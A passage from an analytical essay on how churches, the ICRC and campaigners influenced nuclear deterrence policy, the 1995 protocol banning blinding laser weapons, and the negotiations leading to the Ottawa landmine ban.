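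The bishops did not reject deterrence, although this reasoning seems to rule it out altogether. John Paul II had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence could still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament, and the bishops also thought that a balance of forces helped to protect the independence of smaller nations. For these reasons they accepted deterrence on three conditions: its only purpose must be to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, a state must seek only enough weapons to deter and not superiority, and each change must make disarmament more likely. They therefore opposed missiles that were both vulnerable to attack and able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, since such weapons were most useful in a first strike.

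Critics attacked the compromise from both sides. William O'Brien, a political scientist cited in Time, pointed out that deterrence fails if the enemy is certain nobody will ever use the weapons. A Soviet leader who believed American presidents would obey the bishops would have had less to fear, and the letter has no convincing answer to this. Some bishops thought that deterrence had never led to disarmament and that governments would use a conditional acceptance to justify more weapons. They had some reason to worry, since the White House repeatedly said it disagreed with nothing in the letter.

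The bishops of the United Methodist Church, which had about 10 million members, refused any such compromise. In a letter adopted in April 1986, they wrote that deterrence "cannot receive the church's blessing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*. They also rejected Reagan's planned missile defence. But one of the bishops in charge described the documents as "pastoral and prophetic words" and not a consensus of the church, the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics* reported.

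Sojourners' *Evangelists Of Shalom* (1986) expressed hope that the Methodist letter would help remove moral approval for nuclear weapons, since the Catholic bishops had just begun to review their own position. The bishops kept their conditional acceptance of deterrence. The Methodists' stricter teaching had no obvious effect on policy either, though it came late, when the superpowers were already negotiating. The Catholic letter had worried the White House more, because it appeared between two elections and addressed voters whom Reagan had only just won.

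### Whether Catholics changed their minds

American Catholics had traditionally been hawkish, and the most devout had often been the most nationalistic. In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, Wald (1992) used national surveys to see whether the letter changed this, and found a "sharp but short-lived" reaction against military spending among Catholics, strongest among those with close ties to the church. The sociologist Andrew Greeley had earlier estimated that Catholic opposition to weapons spending rose by 20% between 1983 and 1984. By 1985, however, Catholics were only 5% more likely than Protestants to think that the United States spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter.

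Even the short-lived shift is open to doubt. The survey asked about spending on "the military, armaments and defense" in general, while the bishops were mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. In 1984 the pollsters tried new wordings on part of the sample. Two other researchers found a clear difference between Catholics and Protestants only among people who heard the old question, and concluded that the wording had produced it. Wald thought the old question was more precise, but with so few years of data it is hard to be sure who is right.

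The letter seems not to have reached most Catholics. Four years after its release, fewer than a third said they had heard of it. The bishops' conference distributed information but gave parishes no programme for discussing it, and in a survey of the Richmond diocese, only 10% of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. In 1989, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, compared with more than 70% for abortion. Wald also cites research, including an experiment, in which people were no more likely to accept the letter's message when they knew it came from bishops. This casts doubt on the idea that the bishops' standing persuaded people, although the bishops did bring the subject to public attention.

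### The Dutch churches and the cruise missiles

Dutch churches put far more effort into parishes. Catholic and Protestant churches founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) in 1966, and in 1977 it launched a campaign to "help rid the world of nuclear weapons", starting with the Netherlands. *IKV Messages 1976/1977* (1977) set out a plan to mobilise people from the bottom up and free the country of nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center, the council's leaders worked with sympathetic academics, lobbied officials in private and reached the public through newspapers and a network of church communities.

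The campaign was well under way when NATO decided in December 1979 to put 572 new American medium-range missiles in five European countries unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its SS-20 missiles. The Netherlands was to receive 48 cruise missiles. About 400,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam in November 1981, and about 550,000, close to 4% of the Dutch population, did so in The Hague in October 1983. A petition against the missiles later attracted 3.75 million signatures.

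The government postponed its decision more than once. The Christian Democrats led the government for most of this period, and their voters belonged to the same churches as IKV's volunteers. Janssen (1984), in *Le mouvement pour la paix dans les Pays-Bas*, credited the movement with a second delay and thought the missiles might never come. In June 1984 the cabinet shifted responsibility to Moscow by agreeing to accept the missiles only if the Soviet Union had more than the 378 SS-20s it then deployed. By the following autumn NATO counted 441, and in November 1985 the Dutch government approved the missiles, the last of the five governments to do so, as the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan* reported.

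The churches had delayed the missiles for years but had not stopped them. The missiles never arrived because in December 1987, before the Dutch base was ready, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of that range. The delay therefore mattered, but only because two other governments made that agreement.

### The freeze campaign

IKV wanted the Netherlands to act alone. The American researcher Randall Forsberg thought most Americans would never support their own country acting alone. In 1980 she proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. Opponents could not easily dismiss a freeze on both sides as surrender, and voters could understand it without knowing anything about missiles.

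Activists began with local votes. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York for a nuclear freeze, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties. It won in nine of the ten states, although the margin in California, Reagan's home state, was only 52% to 48%. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% of Americans in favour (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*).

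Most large American churches supported the campaign. The Catholic bishops called for a halt in almost the same words as Forsberg, but said nobody should identify their recommendation with any political initiative. Red Cavaney, a White House aide, warned in April 1982 that active clergy would lend the movement "thoughtful moral weight". Cavaney advised against deriding its supporters because their beliefs might have moral roots.

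Congress was less committed than the voters. In May 1983, in the same week as the bishops' vote, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but it was non-binding and left the superpowers to decide when and how to stop. Soon afterwards Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn, and Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, credits a parallel campaign with helping to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. Cortright led a disarmament group at the time and is not a neutral judge, but if he is right, that campaign helped change what the United States built, which the freeze resolution never did.

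### What moved Reagan, and what moved Moscow

Wittner argues that the campaign nevertheless changed Reagan's policy. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. In a 1998 book on protest and American arms control, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf likewise argued that activists can push a government to cooperate with a rival. The book cites Reagan's communications director, who recalled that the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme.

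White House files support part of this, showing that officials worried about the movement and planned to take over its language. It is harder to tell whether Reagan changed his policy or only how he defended it. Some historians believe he had hated nuclear weapons all along. In March 1983 he announced a plan for a missile defence that he said would make them obsolete, and some of his allies liked the idea partly because it would undercut the freeze. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan play down the movement, while former members have written most of its history.

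The 1987 treaty is a better test, because it led both sides to destroy weapons. Supporters of NATO's policy credit the deployment of American missiles, arguing that the Soviet Union had no reason to give up its SS-20s while the West had nothing comparable to trade. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and four years later Moscow accepted what it had earlier refused. Gorbachev lends this argument some support in his memoirs, where he compares one of the new missiles, the Pershing II, to a pistol at his country's head.

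But the terms of the treaty owed something to the protests. In November 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel the deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped its medium-range missiles, an offer known as the zero option. According to an article by Wittner for History News Network, officials chose it because they expected Moscow to refuse, which would let the deployments go ahead. The same article quotes Reagan's recollection that the offer "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". The offer came a few weeks after huge demonstrations there and before the American freeze had become a national movement, so European protesters are more likely than American ones to have influenced it.

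Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Washington might never have offered the zero option without the protests, but Moscow would have had less reason to accept it if the protests had stopped the deployments. Neither explains why Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. He later credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking, but he was courting Western opinion and had reason to flatter them. The Soviet economy also gave him good reason to end an expensive arms race.

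### From *Pacem in Terris* to the condemnation of possession

The popes moved more slowly than the protesters, but they eventually went further than the American bishops had. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII issued the letter *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), which called on states to reduce their stockpiles equally and simultaneously and then to ban nuclear weapons. He wrote that lasting peace had to rest on trust and not on equal arsenals. Two years later the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide assembly of Catholic bishops, condemned the destruction of whole cities but did not specifically judge deterrence. John Paul II provisionally accepted deterrence in a 1982 statement.

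The American bishops had already warned, in a statement quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, that if hope of disarmament through negotiations disappeared, the church would almost certainly have to condemn possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them. In 1993, in USCCB's *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace*, they described a disagreement among Catholics over whether that point had come. Some thought the large cuts since the Cold War had met the bishops' conditions, while others thought the nuclear powers clearly had no intention of disarming completely, even with the Soviet threat gone.

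Pope Francis settled the Vatican's position on possessing nuclear weapons. In November 2017, two months after the Holy See joined the treaty banning them, he told a disarmament conference in Rome that he firmly condemned the threat of their use and "their very possession". He cited the risk of accidents and the effects on people and the environment. In Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. His successor, Leo XIV, maintained this position in August 2025, writing on the eightieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing that nuclear arms offend our shared humanity.

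No nuclear-armed state gave up a weapon in response to Francis's teaching. Within three months of his speech in Rome, the Trump administration announced a new low-yield warhead for American submarines. In February 2020 President Emmanuel Macron defended the French arsenal and declined to choose between moral absolutism and cynical power politics. Britain, which had been reducing its stockpile, raised the ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021. These governments had far less to fear from the pope than Reagan's advisers thought they had to fear from the American bishops in 1982. Francis's teaching was stricter than the bishops', but no mass movement in these countries was demanding that their governments follow it.

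## Proving harm before a weapon spreads: the Red Cross and blinding lasers

When the ICRC began to work against blinding lasers in the late 1980s, it had no mass movement behind it and hardly any victims to point to. Armies already used lasers to measure distances to targets and guide bombs, and these could injure the eyes of anyone in the beam, but a blinding laser would be designed to do so. The eye is vulnerable because its lens focuses the beam on a tiny spot and concentrates the energy about 100,000 times, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy the centre of the retina.

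*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives the fullest account of the campaign. Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and drew on her own experience of the negotiations, so she knew the details but was not a neutral observer.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend, to note that existing law might already forbid using lasers to blind soldiers. A few states interested in such weapons objected. Most of the others had never heard of them and thought they were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations that year and the next, and met the same indifference. Sweden had been trying since 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995).

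### Four expert meetings

The ICRC searched military journals to see whether anyone was developing blinding lasers. Several articles suggested that someone was, so it called a meeting of experts, which led to three more meetings.

The first meeting, in June 1989, brought together specialists in laser weapons, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. They discussed whether armies were likely to acquire the weapons in large numbers, whether the weapons would usually blind the people they hit, and whether the law already forbade this or ought to. They recommended further study.

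The second meeting, in mid-1990, dealt with the technology and its effects on the eye, and a report by the ICRC (1994) summarises the findings. The lasers under development could blind people permanently at a kilometre or more. At that distance the beam could be about 50 centimetres wide, so soldiers would not need to aim very carefully, and a battery pack held enough shots to sweep a battlefield. Nobody would hear or see the beam. Surgeons could not repair a damaged retina, and goggles could block only a limited range of known wavelengths.

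The ICRC held the third meeting, in November 1990, because governments that opposed any regulation said blindness was no worse than other war injuries and better than death. Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists reviewed statistics on battle wounds, compared the resulting disabilities, and judged blindness exceptionally severe even compared with the worst of the others. No artificial device could replace sight, and learning to live without it took long and difficult training, which most newly blind people were too depressed to do well. Eye injuries had risen from 0.5% of all injuries in the nineteenth century to between 5% and 9% in the Vietnam War, mainly because of weapons that scatter fragments. If armies routinely blinded soldiers, serious eye damage might account for 25% to 50% of all casualties. Nobody had yet fought such a war, however, and the forecast depended on the lasers working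 as well in battle as their designers hoped.

The fourth meeting, in April 1991, considered law and policy. It included 37 government officials from 22 countries, who attended in a personal capacity, as the scientists at Pugwash did. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding infantry, but most wanted a specific rule and favoured a new protocol to the CCW.

Their governments were less willing. When the ICRC circulated a draft resolution later that year, the few states that wanted the weapons objected, and many others saw no urgency. The conference that was to consider the draft did not meet until 1995. The ICRC published the findings of all four meetings in one volume and sent it to every state.

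### Whether it is better to blind than to kill

The US Army's senior lawyer had made the opposing case in a September 1988 memorandum, which the ICRC later published (ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988)). The memorandum argued that an army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier, and that no rule requires wounds to heal when the war ends. It called a laser that only blinded "more humane" than shell fragments, bullets and mines, which also blind people and often kill them. It also warned that a ban would create a contradiction. A gunner could lawfully use a laser to measure the distance to an enemy tank, even if it blinded soldiers riding on the tank, but could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres from it.

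The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a list of questions and answers for sceptics, responded to the first point. The ICRC argued that armies would use lasers alongside guns. A soldier who fired a laser from far away could not tell whether it had disabled the target, so he would probably fire a gun too, and a blinded opponent could not take cover or fire back. The ICRC therefore expected as many deaths as before and many more blind survivors.

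Comparing blindness with death was also misleading, because most wounded soldiers survive. In studies of particular wars, 10% of casualties were permanently incapacitated and 60% recovered completely, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Many of the people hit by a laser would otherwise have had a wound that healed. This is the ICRC's best argument, because it rests on what other weapons had done. The ICRC's prediction that troops would go on to shoot the people they had blinded was plausible but untested.

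The supposed contradiction is less serious than it looks. The laws of war often treat deliberate and incidental harm differently: they forbid attacks on civilians but accept that an attack on a military target may kill some. The memorandum claimed that no weapon was lawful against one combatant but unlawful against another in closely related circumstances. But the ICRC pointed out that some military manuals already allowed explosive bullets against objects but not people.

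Even with good answers, the ICRC had difficulty persuading officials with arguments about soldiers' suffering. Officials readily accepted that the law should protect civilians, but many found it harder to accept that it should limit what armies did to one another's soldiers in battle. The principle of distinction was little help, because a soldier can aim a laser at least as precisely as a rifle. The ICRC had to rely on the rule against unnecessary suffering, which nobody had clearly defined, and apply it to a weapon that did not kill. It therefore also argued that civilians would be at risk, because a laser that clipped onto a rifle would be cheap and easy to hide, and would soon reach terrorists and criminals.

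### The campaign of 1994 and 1995

The ICRC's opportunity was a conference that governments had agreed to hold in Vienna in 1995 to review the CCW. Its main purpose was to tighten the rules on landmines, but Sweden insisted that the agenda leave room for a new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke on lasers favoured a ban. By January 1995 the number of supporters had grown to 25. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all, but under the consensus rule a single opponent could block it.

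In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure, which was easier to use than its volume of expert reports. The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and in the title the ICRC asked whether lasers would be the gas of the 1990s. ICRC delegates visited governments, and national Red Cross societies lobbied politicians at home. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and the American Blinded Veterans Association joined the call for a ban, and several influential members of Pugwash also worked for one. Veterans were useful allies because nobody could easily dismiss them as ignorant of war.

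In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco displayed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, Norinco wrote that one of the device's main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod, and Norinco claimed it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. Doswald-Beck thought the leaflet helped the campaign, because ministries that had believed such weapons were decades away could now see one on sale. It also bore out the experts' warning that the weapons would spread beyond a few rich armies.

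In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten blinding-laser programmes in the United States and complained of secrecy and weak oversight. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, but it could burn a retina 3,000 feet away. Doswald-Beck writes that the report, the press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC prompted the Pentagon to review its policy.

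Pressure also came from Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already asked President Clinton to support a protocol, but he replied in February 1995 that it would distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls this unconvincing, since the same politicians were leading the effort in Congress to ban landmines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry. Arkin also cites the influence of the American commander in Somalia, who had refused earlier that year to let troops use experimental lasers to dazzle people.

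On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and announced support for an international ban. The day before, the Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the laser rifles and 25 training versions, the first part of a planned $275 million programme for about 2,500 weapons at $85,000 to $100,000 each. By some estimates, the United States had already spent more than $400 million on researching and testing tactical lasers.

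Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded the new policy to protect the rifle, which it could describe as a weapon against optics. But on 5 October, as delegates in Vienna finished the text of the ban, the deputy defense secretary cancelled the programme. A Pentagon spokesman said the United States wanted to take the lead and stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading.

### What Protocol IV prohibits

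The ICRC had wanted a single sentence that prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. Several governments would accept a ban on blinding with lasers but not a general one. Britain and the United States also feared that prosecutors would charge their soldiers with war crimes if a rangefinder accidentally blinded someone. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims of blinding and not about possible defendants. Most states would have accepted the general ban, but decisions required consensus, which gave the doubters more influence. A few of the states most concerned worked out a compromise on 3 October and presented it as the only possible compromise.

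Article 1 of the protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The word "specifically" nearly created a large loophole. The American delegation said it covered a weapon with several functions if one was to blind, but the French delegation thought it meant "exclusively". The ICRC persuaded delegates to write the American reading into the text, so the ban applies when blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The article also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone, as Austria had urged. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that inspectors would then have to verify compliance.

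Under Article 2, states must take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers. This puts the duty on the state rather than the individual soldier, as Britain and the United States had wanted.

Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, including lasers used against optical equipment. Negotiators added this last phrase late in the talks, and it is the most disputed part of the protocol. A laser can overload an electronic sensor without hurting anyone. But binoculars gather the beam and pass it to the eye, so a laser fired at them blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, regards the phrase as a significant exemption for weapons that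 really target the eye. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but a government that wanted to keep an anti-optics laser could still cite the phrase in its defence.

The ICRC's experts only partly succeeded in shaping Article 4's definition of permanent blindness. Some delegates wanted to define it by a score on the standard eye chart. The ICRC brought John Marshall, a leading specialist on laser injuries, to Vienna to explain that the chart measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates added a description of disabling and irreversible loss of sight but kept a threshold of vision worse than 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200 feet.

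The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. Within three weeks an Army legal memorandum argued that states had meant to prohibit only mass blinding, so that blinding an individual enemy was still lawful. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the argument. He wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". American policy was now stricter than the protocol, which does not forbid development.

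### How good a precedent it is

In July 1998 the ICRC announced that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield for the first time since 1868 (statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). Campaigners against autonomous weapons later cited the example. The claim is broadly right, but it is safer to say that the ban came before any army had adopted the weapon on a large scale. Britain had put a laser called the Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall, 1997) cites reports that it caused Argentine aircraft to crash in the Falklands War of 1982, as well as conflicting official statements about whether Britain used it there at all. The United States sent two types of laser weapon to the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them. An American soldier in that war lost the sight of one eye after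 a flash from an Iraqi bunker. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims, although the flash may have come from a rangefinder.

A more damaging objection is that the powers that accepted the ban gave up very little. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said after the reversal that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Human Rights Watch concluded much the same after interviewing people in the American programmes. A laser needs a clear line of sight, its operator can hardly tell whether it has hit anyone, and long-range guided weapons already did most of what it offered. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and had reason to play down the weapon's value, but an Army general had also admitted in 1994 that hundreds of millions of dollars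 had produced nothing in regular service. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, also calls the military utility limited.

The powers also kept the lasers they valued most. Rangefinders and bomb-guidance systems remained legal, and a generous reading of Article 3 also allowed lasers used against optics. The United States stood to gain from the ban because its troops relied heavily on binoculars and sights, and Pentagon planners believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. A realist would say that a strong army gave up a weapon it did not need to deny it to weaker ones.

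This explains why the ban was easy to accept, but not why Washington changed its mind in 1995. The military disadvantages of lasers were much the same in January, when the American delegation said that the difficulties of a protocol outweighed any humanitarian benefit. In the following months the Chinese leaflet appeared, Human Rights Watch exposed the programmes and Congress intervened. These events led Perry to ask what the weapons were for, and he found few senior officers willing to defend blinding. But parts of the armed forces wanted lasers. The Army had just ordered its laser rifle, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser against enemy optics fourteenth among 29 items it needed for close combat. The Pentagon's cancellation of the rifle is the best evidence that stigma affected conduct, because its lawyers could have defended the weapon under the exemption for optics. This evidence is not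 conclusive, because the rifle had also done badly in early field tests for being too heavy.

The ICRC took on the burden of proving the harm blinding lasers would do, and met much of it before there were many victims. In 1986 its allies had asked governments to condemn a weapon that most of them did not believe in. By 1995 the ICRC could tell them what the weapon did to the eye, why nobody could treat the injury and how blindness compared with other wounds. That evidence might not have been enough against a weapon that armies already depended on.

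Dazzling lasers, which are supposed to overwhelm the eye only briefly, are harder for the protocol to deal with. It does not ban them, because their designers do not intend permanent blindness. The ICRC warned in the 1990s that the energy needed to dazzle was so close to the energy that blinds that soldiers could hardly control the result in battle, and that in daylight the laser would inevitably cause permanent harm. Some laser experts thought that dazzling might be possible at night, though still risky. The same device can dazzle at one distance and blind at a shorter one, so a lot depends on what its makers say it is for and how carefully troops use it.

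Proving misuse is also difficult. Ukrainian authorities recorded at least three incidents after 2014 in which soldiers or border guards suffered eye injuries. In one, in July 2016, three border guards were badly hurt near Donetsk. The Ukrainian military suspected that Russia was testing blinding lasers there, but the reports lacked independent confirmation. The protocol contains no procedure for investigating such an accusation. Austria had proposed requiring parties at least to consult one another about alleged problems, but the delegates in Vienna ran out of time to consider this.

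## Negotiating outside the consensus forum: the landmine ban

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 could not agree on landmines, its main subject. Nearly every army owned mines, and mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month. Two years later most governments accepted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it in a separate forum, where the United States, Russia and China could not block it.

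### How mines became an issue

An anti-personnel mine holds between 10 and 250 grams of explosive and goes off under 5 to 50 kilograms of pressure, so a child's step can be enough. Anti-tank mines need 100 kilograms or more, and campaigners did not try to ban them. Armies traditionally laid anti-personnel mines to slow attackers or steer them into gunfire. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) describes how, from the Vietnam War onwards, poorly trained forces in long civil wars increasingly laid these mines where civilians lived. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia used mines to fence off villagers' land, then leased it back to them in return for most of the crop.

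Surgeons, deminers and aid workers dealt with the damage mines did. ICRC doctors saw more and more mine injuries in their hospitals. According to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999), relief, refugee and development organisations had to rearrange their programmes around mined roads and fields. In October 1992 six organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), with Jody Williams as coordinator. Handicap International, Medico International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation worked with the wounded, the Mines Advisory Group cleared mines, and Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights documented the damage.

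The ICRC called for a total ban in February 1994. In 1995 it launched a public campaign with a potential audience of over 700 million people, something it had never done before, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*.

### How campaigners changed the argument

Richard Price's 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* is the best-known explanation of how groups with no say in defence policy persuaded governments that a standard weapon was no longer in their interest. Price identified four techniques: spreading information, building networks, linking the new cause to older taboos, and making the military justify itself.

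The information about landmines was mostly numbers. The US State Department estimated in the early 1990s that 84 million mines lay uncleared in 64 countries. A mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to remove. United Nations teams cleared some 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and rebels laid between two and five million. These figures led people to see scattered accidents as a single world crisis, but some of them were too high. By 1998 the State Department had lowered its estimate to between 59 and 69 million, a drop too large to be explained by clearance on the scale of 1994. The correction came after the treaty and did it no harm, perhaps because the case for a ban was based on amputees whom surgeons had treated.

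The ICBL was a deliberately loose network with no central office, and each member chose work that suited its own country. It grew to more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries. Williams says the campaign relied on fax and telephone until well into 1996, although people often credit e-mail for its growth, and that its cooperation with governments came mostly from meeting officials in person. The ICRC complemented the campaign. The ICBL could denounce a government by name, which the ICRC's neutrality forbade, and the ICRC employed former officers who could talk to armed forces as colleagues.

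The third technique, which Price called grafting, was to base the case against mines on existing moral rules. Mines seemed to break both of the main rules on weapons. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or farmer, and may do so decades after the war, which conflicts with the rule of distinction between soldiers and civilians. It also drives dirt and debris deep into the wound, and ICRC surgeons ranked the injuries among the worst they regularly treated. This supported the charge that mines caused unnecessary suffering. The ICRC pointed out that one Canadian mine contained 9.4 grams of explosive and a Soviet one 240, far more than it takes to put a soldier out of action. Campaigners also drew on the taboo against weapons of mass destruction. The ICRC wrote that mines had probably killed and injured more people in fifty years than nuclear and chemical weapons combined.

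The last technique was to reverse the burden of proof. Campaigners asked governments to prove that they needed mines, and asked why some governments paid for clearance abroad while their own companies exported mines. The ICRC gave the example of a company that makes $2 profit on each mine and pays 10% of that in tax. To cover a $1 million donation for mine clearance, the government would need the company to sell five million mines, which would cost other people between $1 billion and $5 billion to remove.

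### The ICRC asks whether mines work

The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) challenged the military most directly. Two years earlier the ICRC had invited military experts from various governments to Geneva, and they had unanimously called the mine a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. Few governments had offered any evidence for this, so the ICRC commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, to examine how armies had used mines in practice. Blagden had worked in combat engineering and weapons research and then advised the United Nations on demining.

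Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts, from North Africa in 1942 to the border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. In February 1996, eight serving and retired officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva. They added cases from their own experience and agreed on the conclusions. Fifty-five officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions in a personal capacity by August 1997. They included a former British commander in the Gulf and former chiefs of staff from Canada, France and Croatia, but nobody from the United States, Russia or China.

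The cases cast doubt on the military value of mines. In Rhodesia in the 1970s, guerrillas used shovels to cross a 359-kilometre minefield. Chinese troops in Korea dug up United Nations mines for their own use, and the Viet Cong stole American ones. Iraq laid about nine million mines in and around Kuwait before the Gulf War of 1991, yet one American division broke through in two hours instead of the 18 it had expected. In 1988 South African engineers persuaded their commanders not to lay a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia because it would cost millions, take months to lay and delay an enemy by perhaps half an hour.

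The ICRC study found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. At best they had marginal tactical value, and only under conditions that armies seldom met: a short war between disciplined professionals, a fairly static front, and enough time and money to mark, watch and later clear the minefields. The wars between India and Pakistan came closest to meeting them. The officers involved in the study thought that irregular forces found mines quite useful for harassing and controlling civilians. They concluded that the humanitarian harm far outweighed the limited military utility and that governments should ban the weapon urgently.

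The study has weaknesses. The ICRC had already decided to seek a ban when it commissioned the work. The study used only public sources, and military historians had written so little about anti-personnel mines that the lack of evidence for their value proves less than it seems to. Deciding the outcome of a war is also a standard that few single weapons would meet. Commanders use mines to gain minutes or to protect a position at night, and the study itself records that United Nations forces in Korea considered them vital to their defences. Australia's defence minister objected that Australian troops in Vietnam had fenced, mapped and later cleared their minefields, contrary to what Blagden had written. American and British army studies of alternatives had found no obvious replacement.

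The study only needed to show that armies had never demonstrated that mines were useful, not that mines were useless, and its critics had little answer to that. It also let a foreign minister who favoured a ban quote generals against the defence ministry. The ICRC still disputes the military value of mines, arguing in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* (2025) that precise modern weapons leave little use for static ones.

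### From Geneva to Ottawa

Protocol II of the CCW had regulated landmines since 1980. It did not apply to civil wars, where most mines were laid, and it allowed plastic mines that detectors could not find. Only 57 states had joined the convention by the end of 1995. The review conference that had opened in Vienna continued in Geneva and adopted an amended protocol by consensus on 3 May 1996. The new version covered civil wars, required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and made those who laid mines responsible for removing them. But states could keep using mines and could delay some of the new technical requirements for up to nine years. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a government could claim that a mine had some other primary purpose.

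According to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), more than 40 states already wanted a total ban. Maslen and Herby both worked for the ICRC and took part in the final negotiations. During the Geneva session, the ICBL had begun meeting sympathetic governments as a group. As the conference closed, Canada invited them to Ottawa that October to discuss what to do next.

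Fifty states took part in the Ottawa meeting, including the United States, Britain and France, and another 24 observed. They expected to plan steps towards a ban. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines. The United Nations secretary-general, the ICRC's president and the ICBL supported the idea at once. Even the governments most committed to a ban were "horrified", Williams recalls, but they had just publicly called for one and could hardly refuse to negotiate it.

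A core group of governments, including Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium and South Africa, then worked with the campaigners to organise the talks. Within weeks, Austria circulated a draft that borrowed from the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly called for a ban by 157 votes to none, with ten abstentions. Meetings followed in Vienna, Bonn and, in June 1997, Brussels, where 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration supporting the Austrian draft and the deadline.

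When the final negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September, only states that had endorsed that declaration could vote, and everyone else attended as an observer. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. Both rules favoured a strong text, because opponents could not vote and any remaining doubters had no veto. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had drawn attention to mine victims in Angola that January, died the day before the conference opened, and the press followed the talks closely. Jakob Selebi, the South African chairman, concluded them in under three weeks.

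### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States came to Oslo hoping to join the treaty on certain terms. Maslen and Herby record four of its requests.

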